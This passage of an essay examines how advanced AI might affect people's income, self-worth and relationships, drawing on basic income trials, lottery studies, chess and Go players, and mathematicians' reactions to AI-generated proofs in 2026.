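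These figures are for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are. World output is roughly $115 trillion, and a 20% claim on it would give each of 8.2 billion people about $2,800 a year. That would transform the lives of the poorest, but Drago and Laine doubt that states would extend such payments to foreigners.

### The intelligence curse

A government doesn't have a reason to pay a dividend just because it can afford one. Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A state that taxes wages gains from good schools, since educated people earn more, but a state that gets its revenue from AI doesn't benefit this way. Drago and Laine argue that such a state would have no incentive to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers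 for their children.

Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse, because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and because an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials.

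Some autocrats with oil do provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had income from natural resources slightly above $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers' policies depend on what threatens their hold on power. Oman's sultan took over during a rebellion, and schools and clinics were one way to win people over. This makes Oman's example less reassuring, because a ruler with robot soldiers might not need popular support.

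Norway is the most encouraging example. It invests its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Spending 3% of the fund a year would come to about $9,000 per person, although Norway spends the money on public services rather than sending out cheques. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, which may explain its success. A study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) fits this explanation. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

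This is good news for today's rich democracies, which resemble Norway before it found oil much more than Equatorial Guinea. But it is only partly reassuring, because the Norwegian state still needs its workers. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxing what Norwegians earn and buy. No democracy has ever had a population that contributed almost nothing to its budget.

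Trammell and Ho call the gloomy view perhaps "too fatalistic". Almost every developed country makes large payments to disabled, destitute and elderly people, whose labour employers don't value much, and nothing inherently prevents this from continuing. A rich person who evades tax today faces courts funded by other taxpayers, and the same arrangement could keep the owners of robots paying tax. But the elderly are an unusually favourable example, because they vote in large numbers, their children work, and nearly everyone who pays for their pensions hopes to collect one.

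Drago and Laine reject the idea that the curse is inevitable. They want stronger democratic institutions and AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. In an established democracy, the payments seem less likely to end abruptly than to lag further and further behind growth because nobody has to worry much about the people who live on them. Voters would be wise to secure the dividend, or shares that nobody can easily take away, while employers and governments still need their work, because they will have less to bargain with by the time most people need the money.

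### What regular cash did for people

Even a secure income might not help people think well of themselves. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) points out that researchers who forecast which jobs AI will replace rarely ask how this will affect people's well-being. The best evidence therefore comes from trials that gave people money for other reasons.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman founded, ran one of the largest basic income studies, in Texas and Illinois. For three years, it paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Their average household income was $29,000 a year, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid to participants. The results did not show that cash solves the problem of losing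 work, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding because its products may put people out of work.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) found large but temporary improvements in stress and in whether people had enough to eat. Sarah Miller, who led the health study, said in the University of Michigan's *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (2024) that the gains in stress and mental health disappeared after about a year. She found no effect on physical health. OpenResearch concluded, in a report quoted by Futurism, that "cash alone cannot address challenges such as chronic health conditions," and also listed childcare and housing costs among those challenges.

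Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that recipients worked a little less than the control group, by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. The share who were working or looking for work was also 2 percentage points lower. Recipients spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure.

The effect may have faded because people got used to the money. They also knew the payments would stop, which could have made them anxious in the third year but is a weaker explanation for the second. A dividend for life would remove that worry, though people would still get used to it.

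Finland's experiment had more positive results, but the evidence for them is weaker. The government randomly selected 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving unemployment benefits, as *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* explains, and paid them €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 whether or not they looked for work or found it. They couldn't refuse to take part. The control group was everyone else on the same benefits, about 173,000 people according to WBCSD's *Universal basic income seems to improve employment and well being*. Because €560 was close to the basic unemployment benefit after tax, the experiment mostly tested the effect of paying people about the same money with fewer conditions.

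Finland's basic income experiment made little difference to how much recipients worked. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) reports no overall effect on employment in the first year. From November 2017 to October 2018, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group, but stricter unemployment benefit rules took effect during that period and affected the two groups differently.

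Recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group, and less depressed and lonely. They were also more confident about their future and their ability to influence things, which is closer to self-worth than anything in the American results. This fits David Fryer's view that unemployment hurts people mainly by taking away control over their lives. However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the phone survey, and contented recipients may have been more likely to answer. The researchers ran the survey only once, just before the experiment ended, so the results don't show whether the benefits were fading.

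Interviews with 81 recipients suggest that the money helped some people much more than others. Some took up voluntary work or cared for relatives. People who were already active became more so, but the money didn't seem to solve the problems of those who were struggling before they received it. A few felt under more pressure to find a job, even though they no longer had to look for one.

### Lottery winners in Sweden

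Lottery winners keep their money, so they are a better guide to lasting income. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning but won little or nothing. The large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The main reason seemed to be that winners were happier with their finances. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

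In an earlier study with Matthew Notowidigdo, the same economists found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize. Someone who won $1 million would earn about $11,000 less each year, which suggests that most winners kept working but cut back a little.

The prize money improved the Swedes' judgement of their lives more than their moods. Long-term unemployment harms that same judgement most among Germans, so a large, permanent income might repair some of the damage. But most of the Swedes could still call themselves nurses or bus drivers, and the study can't show how they would have felt about the money if their occupations had disappeared when they won it.

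None of these studies tested an income paid to everyone for life. The American and Finnish payments were temporary, and the Swedish prizes went to only a few people. Alaska comes closer because it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs. But it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to live on.

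### A benefit or a share

Whether people receive the same sum as a favour or as something they own may matter more to their self-respect than another few thousand dollars. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argued in 1998 that benefits with strict conditions can force people into a "shameful revelation". To qualify, claimants have to convince an official, and perhaps themselves, that nobody will pay for anything they can do. Nobody has to prove this to receive a dividend that goes to everyone. Such a dividend supports recognition self-respect, because people receive it as citizens with the same standing as those who still have jobs.

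A negative income tax can produce exactly the same incomes as a universal basic income, but it divides people into those who pay and those who receive. In a country where half of adults still worked, people could easily come to see the payers as respectable and the receivers as not. The negative income tax, though cheaper, may therefore be worse for self-worth during the years when its lower cost matters most.

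Appraisal self-respect is harder to provide, since people can't take much pride in a cheque that everybody gets. The men in the Rohingya camps seemed to think less of themselves when they received cash without work. A translator could reasonably regard a dividend as partly earned, a sort of royalty, because language models learned to translate from enormous collections of text that human translators helped to write. That reasoning wouldn't apply to her daughter, who was never a translator and has written nothing that was needed to train a model.

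## What happens to people whose skills machines surpass?

People can take pride in a skill more easily than in a cheque, but perhaps less easily once a machine is better at it. Chess players have lived with machines that surpass them for longer than almost anyone else.

### Chess after 1997

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games in New York. Kasparov told *Wired* in 2020 that he was the first knowledge worker whose job a machine had threatened. He kept his job and led the world rankings until he retired in 2005. Machines soon became far too strong for any human. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

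Chess has flourished since then. Chess.com, the largest chess website, opened in 2007 and passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* rather than from machines. But machines didn't put people off chess, and they may have helped a little. A free program can show a beginner where her game went wrong, and a bar at the side of the screen shows spectators who is winning when they can't judge for themselves.

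Chess careers survived too. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for a prize fund of $2.5 million at the 2024 world championship. Most grandmasters have never earned much from tournaments and teach for a living. A few, most famously Hikaru Nakamura, now have large audiences for their online broadcasts. Computer programs play far better chess in their own championship, but very few people watch it.

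Computers have made chess worse in some ways for the best players. They spend much of their time memorising openings that computers have worked out, and all twelve regular games in the 2018 world championship ended in draws. Magnus Carlsen, who won that match on tie-breaks, later gave up the title because he had no motivation to play another title match. He now promotes a version of chess that shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised openings useless. Computers have also made players suspicious of one another, since anyone with a phone can cheat. In 2019 officials caught a grandmaster who had been using his phone in a toilet cubicle.

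Correspondence chess, in which players send each other moves over weeks or months, allows computer help, and almost every top-level game now ends in a draw. So chess as a contest has done well mainly where players compete without computers.

### Lee Sedol and the game of Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation and the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that losing to AlphaGo had felt like the collapse of his world and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had learned Go as an art, in which a player's moves expressed his personality.

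He may have had other reasons to stop. Top Go players tend to peak in their twenties, and he had been in a dispute with the Korean professionals' association since 2016. But he gave much the same explanation five years later, when he had little reason to make it up. Crocker and Wolfe's theory fits him well. He seems to have staked his self-worth on being the best at Go, and after 2016 being the best human player no longer meant being the best.

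Other professionals kept playing and got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program preferred. The smaller the gap, the better the decision. They also recorded when a game first departed from every earlier game in their data. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better decisions. They also played new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than before.

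Lee thinks the opposite happened to creativity. He told the *Times* that people used to be in awe of originality in Go and that much of this had gone since AI came. Both could be right, because a player may have memorised a historically new move from a program. The essayist Henrik Karlsson reports that Shin and colleagues attributed about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from AI, and about 60% to moves that differed from what the AI would have played. If that is right, players had learned to think better about Go and weren't only copying.

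Professional Go players differed in how they took to learning from AI. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, then helped DeepMind test it. *Wired* reported that he rose from 633rd in the world to the 300s within months. Shin Jinseo, the Korean who has dominated Go in the 2020s, plays so much like a program that fans call him "Shintelligence". He was 15 when Lee lost to AlphaGo. Someone who grows up learning from a superhuman program never has to give up the belief that the best player is human, which lends some support to Downes's claim that the young will adapt.

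### Why games may be a favourable case

A chess tournament shows which of its human players is best, and stronger machines don't change how those players rank against each other. According to theories of social comparison, players compare themselves with rivals close to their own level.

Deep Blue couldn't make Kasparov redundant by finding better chess moves, because nobody needed the moves for anything outside the game. People plainly value a win at chess even though it has no practical use, and why it should be worth anything is a question for the philosophy of games. A translator's readers, by contrast, want the novel in English and get it whoever translates it, so a machine can make the translator redundant.

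Lee's case is a warning because even playing a game didn't protect him. He wanted more from Go than to beat other people. Many mathematicians likewise want more from mathematics than to beat each other, and they also had reason to think that somebody needed their results.

### Mathematicians who feel a loss

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is impractical to compute approximate answers even slightly better than the ones we can already compute.

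Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist in Texas, had been working towards a proof of that conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career. Aaronson supposes that she felt every emotion at once, and he offers two consolations. The first is that she had always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it, and she was right. The second is that everyone in the field who cared about solving crisply stated problems is now "in the same boat". Moshkovitz's messages that night were mostly about the paper, which she found horribly written and full of "alien craziness". She also thought mathematics might become heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

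The second consolation resembles what Clark found among the unemployed, who felt better when more people around them were out of work too. It helps with the shame of being beaten, but not with the loss Aaronson had described three weeks earlier, after AI helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that he expected never again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Any he did prove would be for enjoyment or edification. He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers.

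On 23 November, three days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture in Aaronson's field. The same day, three computer scientists posted a fast method for a problem Moshkovitz had worked on for about two years, and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes his mood as "thirsty" rather than sad, and ends with a toast to life and a prayer that his children will be glad to live in the coming world.

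Some younger mathematicians find it harder to joke about this. One PhD student, writing anonymously in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), is "heartbroken" and will leave academia after finishing the doctorate. The student says the reason is that the profession is turning into something they don't recognise and didn't sign up for, rather than job security or AI being better at mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor in Connecticut, urged tenured colleagues to read the student's letter because many students think the same way.

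What people miss depends on why they did mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, and he fears for the field. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, cares little about competition and enjoys finding an idea even when somebody else found it long ago. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), he says that the papers he wrote with a lot of help from AI made him far less happy than struggling with a problem for months or suddenly finding a beautiful idea himself.

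Sadhukhan also has a good answer to Amodei's argument that most people have never been the best at anything and don't mind. He says much stronger mathematicians could always have solved the problems he works on, but they didn't have time to pursue every interesting question. That left problems for others to solve, which would no longer be true if AI made exceptional ability available to anyone at any hour. The village doctor from the discussion of Amodei's essay would face the same trouble if the best doctor in the city could also see every patient in the village.

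### Mathematicians who are untroubled or excited

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had spent years leading a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, when Anthropic finished the job first in September. He had as much reason as anyone to be upset, but on 1 October, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he wrote that he wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics. He also takes his unhappy colleagues seriously, and sorts them by the stages of grief. Under depression, he lists a colleague who studies fluids and found the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing", a postdoc thinking of leaving research, and a PhD student who was stuck on a step in a proof that ChatGPT then solved at the first attempt.

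Jonny Evans, a mathematician at Lancaster, doesn't use language models and sees no existential threat in them. In *Many choices lie ahead*, Evans (2026) asks why we would "lose our fascination with deep truths, patterns and connections" just because computers can help. He thinks losing it would be a choice. He is also annoyed with eminent colleagues who speculate about the end of mathematics, because they may drive away the young people who would otherwise carry it on.

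Others have found that AI makes their own work better. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes finally using years of notes he had marked as interesting for later, although the wider effects of AI worry him a great deal. Abhishek Saha, in London, spent a day getting a model to do routine work that used to take weeks. In a post on X, quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he wrote that he was increasingly the conductor and no longer had to be the whole orchestra. But Saha was using a model from before the autumn's proofs, and models will need someone to direct them only until they can manage the work alone.

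Most of the hopeful mathematicians argue in some form that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand, not to accumulate theorems. David Madore, in Paris, admits to being extremely concerned, but maintains in *Letter to a worried student* (2026) that computers cannot do our understanding for us. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people insight. The Riemann hypothesis is true, whatever one calls the argument for it, and a computer has checked every step, but nobody has read all 17 million lines.

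Cynics reply that mathematicians are moving the goalposts, and they have done so before. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote in 2014 that if machines took over research, mathematicians would simply reclassify it as "computation". Buzzard thinks the charge is unfair this time, because the mathematician William Thurston had already made the case for understanding in a well-known 1994 essay. He also repeats an example from Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who refuses to use AI. When two people set a record in the theory of elliptic curves, they explained the geometry behind it. The next two records were equations with no explanation, and mathematicians learned nothing from them.

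It's true that nobody else can understand something for you, just as nobody else can get fit for you. But this argument makes mathematics something people do mostly for their own sake, which doesn't answer Aaronson's complaint that nobody would need him. Mathematicians could still be needed to explain machine proofs to one another, at least while machines explain them badly, but that may not last. On the first night, Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI, so she used OpenAI's model to find out what the paper claimed.

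The profession could at least change what it honours. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, argued in a July lecture that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs, as McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes*. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want to replace the profession's "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to hire people based on talks, discussion and mentoring. These changes would probably help students more than someone like Tsimerman, who already knows that he loves being first.

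These views come only from people who chose to write or speak in public, and no one has surveyed mathematicians in general. Many of the untroubled ones have permanent jobs. Much of what they describe is grief, which people can feel without thinking any less of themselves. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain you have always seen from your bedroom window has gone.

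Aaronson has also suggested that the people who do feel diminished should perhaps "get over ourselves". In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he points out that most people were never needed for scientific discovery, and already find meaning in family, community, art and food. But most of those people are needed for something else, such as driving a bus, and the same machines may take over that work too.

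### Programmers

In Howlett's *The summer AI ate math*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT compares mathematicians to the canary in a coal mine, an early warning for people in many other jobs. Programmers faced the same change at least as early, but they had a more practical reason than mathematicians to feel useful, since somebody was usually waiting for their code.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 64% did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier. The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from over 70% to 60%. These answers are about jobs and tools, not self-worth, and they predate the agents that now often finish a day's work on their own.

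*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) gives more direct evidence of how programmers feel about themselves. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One had expected to miss writing code but found that they enjoyed what they got out of it rather than the writing itself. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their satisfaction at work and called the change the end of an era. A third felt they were coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job. These people work for a company that makes the tools and presumably believe in them more than most, yet many of the quoted remarks are mixed.

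Programmers divide in roughly the way mathematicians do. Those who wanted the finished program are better off, and those who loved the craft have lost some of it. But programmers have less freedom to work without AI. Chess has rules against computer help, and Evans can decline to use language models because a university pays him to think about what interests him. A programmer who prefers to write every line by hand will soon have to explain to an employer why the work takes longer. According to Deci and Ryan's theory, losing that choice would itself be harmful, whatever happened to the programmer's skill.

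Students seem to be turning away from computing as machines get better at it. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Over two years these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates, most of them in the second year. Graduate programmes lost 27%, though they depend heavily on foreign students, some of whom may have stayed away for other reasons.

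Press reports link the fall to AI and to the disappearance of entry-level coding jobs. If that is the explanation, 18-year-olds are avoiding computing more because they don't expect to find paid work than because they think programming is pointless. Chess clubs never faced this problem, because hardly any of their members had expected to be paid.

### Experiments on motivation

Sadhukhan's disappointment with his AI-assisted papers may be common. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments on a similar question, with 3,562 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a performance review or an email, and some of them worked with AI. They all then did a different task alone.

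The people who had used AI did better on the first task, but the advantage didn't carry over to the second. When they went back to working alone, they felt more in control, but according to the researchers' summary, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked alone throughout changed much less.

This is a problem for the hope that people will spend their free time on long, difficult projects of their own. Machines could do most of those projects faster, so people would have to choose to work without them, and anyone who used AI for everything else might find that dull. But the tasks in the experiments were short, and they were not lifelong ambitions. It is reasonable to lose interest in writing a practice email after seeing a chatbot write one. The experiments also measured motivation within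 minutes, so they can't show whether it recovers after a day or a month.

How people use AI may matter as much to their skills as whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just let it write the code. People have to acquire a skill before they can be proud of it, and they tend to learn less when they hand over the work.

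Chess and Go players are the best evidence that the loss of motivation isn't inevitable. Professionals study with superhuman programs for hours a day, then play another person without them and try extremely hard to win. Their opponent is also working alone and spectators care who wins, whereas Wu's participants only had another email to write.

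## Would people still need one another?

Spectators at a chess championship want to watch people play, even though programs play better. Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), calls goods like this "human-intrinsic". People go to concerts partly to watch other people perform, so robots that played just as well couldn't fully replace the musicians. Optimists hope that the same holds for nursing, teaching, friendship and much else. If so, many people would keep some paid work and would know that somebody relies on them, which research on mattering links to self-esteem.

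People want other humans to do things for them for different reasons, and some of those reasons will last longer than others. Catholics go to a priest for confession because their Church recognises no substitute, and better machines don't change that. A collector wants a handmade bowl partly because hardly anyone else can have it. A frightened patient wants a nurse at the bedside partly because the nurse has chosen to sit there. But people also hire humans for some jobs only because no machine can do them yet, and that reason disappears as soon as one can.

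### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can test the preference for human work by showing people the same thing with different accounts of its origin. Blaine Horton and colleagues did this with pictures in 2023, in six experiments with almost 3,000 people. Participants valued art less when it had an AI label, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes experiments on what makes buyers pay more. In one, people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that the sellers would bar a random group of people from buying it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In another, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy rather than one of many, but only 21% more for an AI-generated print. Imas thinks people see anything AI helped to make as endlessly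 reproducible, even if the seller promises to limit the number of copies.

These percentages measure what exclusivity adds, not the price gap between human and AI art. They also have little bearing on most of the jobs Imas hopes will survive, including those of nurses, therapists, teachers and clergy, since patients, for example, don't value a nurse for being unavailable to others.

In nine experiments with 6,282 people, published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues had AI write sympathetic replies to participants' troubles. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. This belief mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, so people seem to accept understanding from a machine more readily than sympathy. Moritz Reis and colleagues found in 2024 that people trusted the same medical advice less if they thought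 it came from AI, or even from a doctor working with AI.

People can strongly prefer a machine's work when they don't know who produced it. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum and asked health professionals to compare a doctor's answer with a chatbot's, without saying which was which. They preferred the chatbot's 79% of the time. The preference for humans therefore mainly protects workers whose customers can tell that they are human. It also gives a clinic that uses AI to answer patients' letters a reason to have a doctor sign the replies.

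### Would the preference keep many people in work?

Imas starts his economic argument with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, and because people can only eat so much, they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, he expects spending and jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what the customer pays for. Starbucks, for instance, tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

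Rich people's spending gives his argument some support. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, a little under a third of all workers.

Trammell has a simple example of how strong this effect could be. Let K be the machine-made goods that each person consumes and L the human-made ones, and suppose that satisfaction is

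u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human work at most one. But the price of a good depends on what one more unit of it is worth to buyers, which falls fast once the good is plentiful. If human work (L) stays at 1 while machine work (K) rises from 1 to 5, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% to 52%, and it reaches 99% when K is 10.

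Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because human work also has to compete with new inventions and with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches. In a reply to Imas, he notes that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet the share we spend on performers is close to zero, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

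He also expects people to run short of time. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and if everyone did, no one would take a taxi with a human driver, even for free. Someone who spends an evening watching a mediocre human comedian gives up an evening of something much better.

Imas correctly replies that performers are only a small part of the relational sector. But most of the 50 million workers he counts have their jobs because no machine can yet dress a wound or keep order in a class of eight-year-olds. Nobody knows how many patients and parents would still insist on a person if machines could do this work. Imas claims less than his examples might suggest. He accepts that labour's share of total income may shrink, and he worries about poorer countries that depend on exporting goods to rich ones.

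He also replies to the objection that not everyone can be an artist by saying that they needn't be Picasso, because it is enough that a customer feels someone made the thing for them. But warmth is also a talent, and some people lack it. The translator, for example, may have picked her trade because it let her sit alone in a quiet room, and she might make a poor hotel receptionist.

### A worse cook who still gains from trade

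Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to expect people to keep working, even if no one prefers humans. The idea is usually credited to David Ricardo, who wrote about it in 1817. A person who is worse than a machine at everything can still gain by trading with the machine's owner.

Suppose the translator and a machine can each either translate or cook:

| | Pages translated in an hour | Meals cooked in an hour |
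|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 4 |
| Translator | 2 | 2 |

In the time the machine takes to cook one meal, it could translate 25 pages. The translator gives up only one page for each meal she cooks, so the two of them can produce the same number of meals and more translated pages if she does the cooking, even though she takes twice as long.

Without trade, she spends four hours a day on each task and produces 8 pages and 8 meals. The owner runs the machine for six hours of translation and two of cooking, and gets 600 pages and 8 meals. Suppose instead that she cooks for all eight hours, makes 16 meals, and sells half of them to the owner for 10 pages each. She ends the day with 8 meals and 80 pages, 72 more pages than before. The machine can then translate all day, so after paying her the owner has 8 meals and 720 pages, 120 more pages than before.

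The example assumes that the owner has only one machine, so any hour it spends cooking is an hour it can't spend translating. An owner who can copy the machine cheaply will get another one to cook. The translator cooks two meals in an hour and a machine cooks them in half an hour, so nobody will pay her more per hour than half an hour of machine time costs. If machine time costs $40 an hour, she can earn up to $20. If copying brings it down to $1, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour, or $4 for an eight-hour day, which won't pay her rent even though she still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

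Cheap machines would also make many of the things she buys cheaper, so $4 would buy more than it does today. But land would not get cheaper, and she needs somewhere to work. Suppose kitchen space costs $2 an hour. A machine makes two meals for $1.50, which covers half an hour of machine time and half an hour of kitchen space. The translator needs the kitchen for a full hour to make the same meals, which costs $2 before wages, so a restaurant would spend more by employing her for nothing than by using the machine.

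Comparative advantage therefore protects people while machines, or the chips that run them, are scarce. Trammell notes that the simplest models predict rising wages even when machines can do everything, but he thinks wages could also fall to zero. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by a start-up that works on automation, predicts that full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. Whether most people do end up better off depends on who owns the investments or receives a dividend.

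People who lose their jobs to AI may miss more than the money. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) cites a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, and a poll in which people strongly preferred new well-paid jobs to income support. She suspects that these answers reflect a fear of becoming unnecessary.

### Living by relationships

The preference for humans is strongest where people want a particular person. Parents go to their daughter's school play even though a film would be better. But people are rarely paid for relationships like this, so relationships might long outlast jobs.

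In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier thinks that without work, relationships would give people their structure, identity and meaning, and the prospect alarms her. She looks at societies that already lived this way. At the court of Louis XIV, the duke of Saint-Simon spent much of his life in disputes over heraldic emblems and what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes. In an American city in the 1980s, the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied rich women who didn't need jobs and spent their time raising money for the opera, hospitals and charities. One of them told her, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

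Collier's most interesting case is the West End of Boston, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. The Italian American families there had jobs but took little of their identity from them. They spent their evenings with the same relatives and childhood friends, and Gans found their social life warm and close. It was also very conformist. Boys who did well at school or wanted an office job could expect merciless bullying. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

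Collier argues that when people's dignity comes from belonging to a group, each member's behaviour reflects on all the others, so they watch one another closely. Most West Enders probably felt accepted, and on Leary's theory self-esteem tracks how accepted people feel. The clever boy had a harder time. A job was one of his ways out, since an employer in another part of town might value his arithmetic regardless of his family ties.

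These societies were unusual in their own ways. Versailles had a king who handed out favours, and Collier points out that the West Enders who wanted something different had mostly moved away before Gans arrived. A secure income would also help the boy to leave, but he would still have to find people elsewhere who wanted him, without a job where he could meet them.

### When the machine is the better helper

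Relationships may also change if people no longer need one another much. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a panel speech, predicts that advanced AI will make people depend less on each other. It argues that the greatest danger comes from tools that "serve human interests too well", not from machines that turn against us. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also lists companionship among the roles in which machines may outcompete people.

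People could come to need one another less without anyone wanting it. Suppose a woman's boiler breaks. She used to ring her brother-in-law, who knows about boilers, but AI gives better answers, at any hour and without impatience, so she asks it instead. He loses a chance to be useful, and neither of them hears the other's news. In *Let Me Google that For You*, Littlejohn describes the warm glow of being asked for help, and now makes a point of sometimes asking friends for things he could look up himself. Few people will do that regularly, because asking a friend is less convenient and most of the glow goes to the friend.

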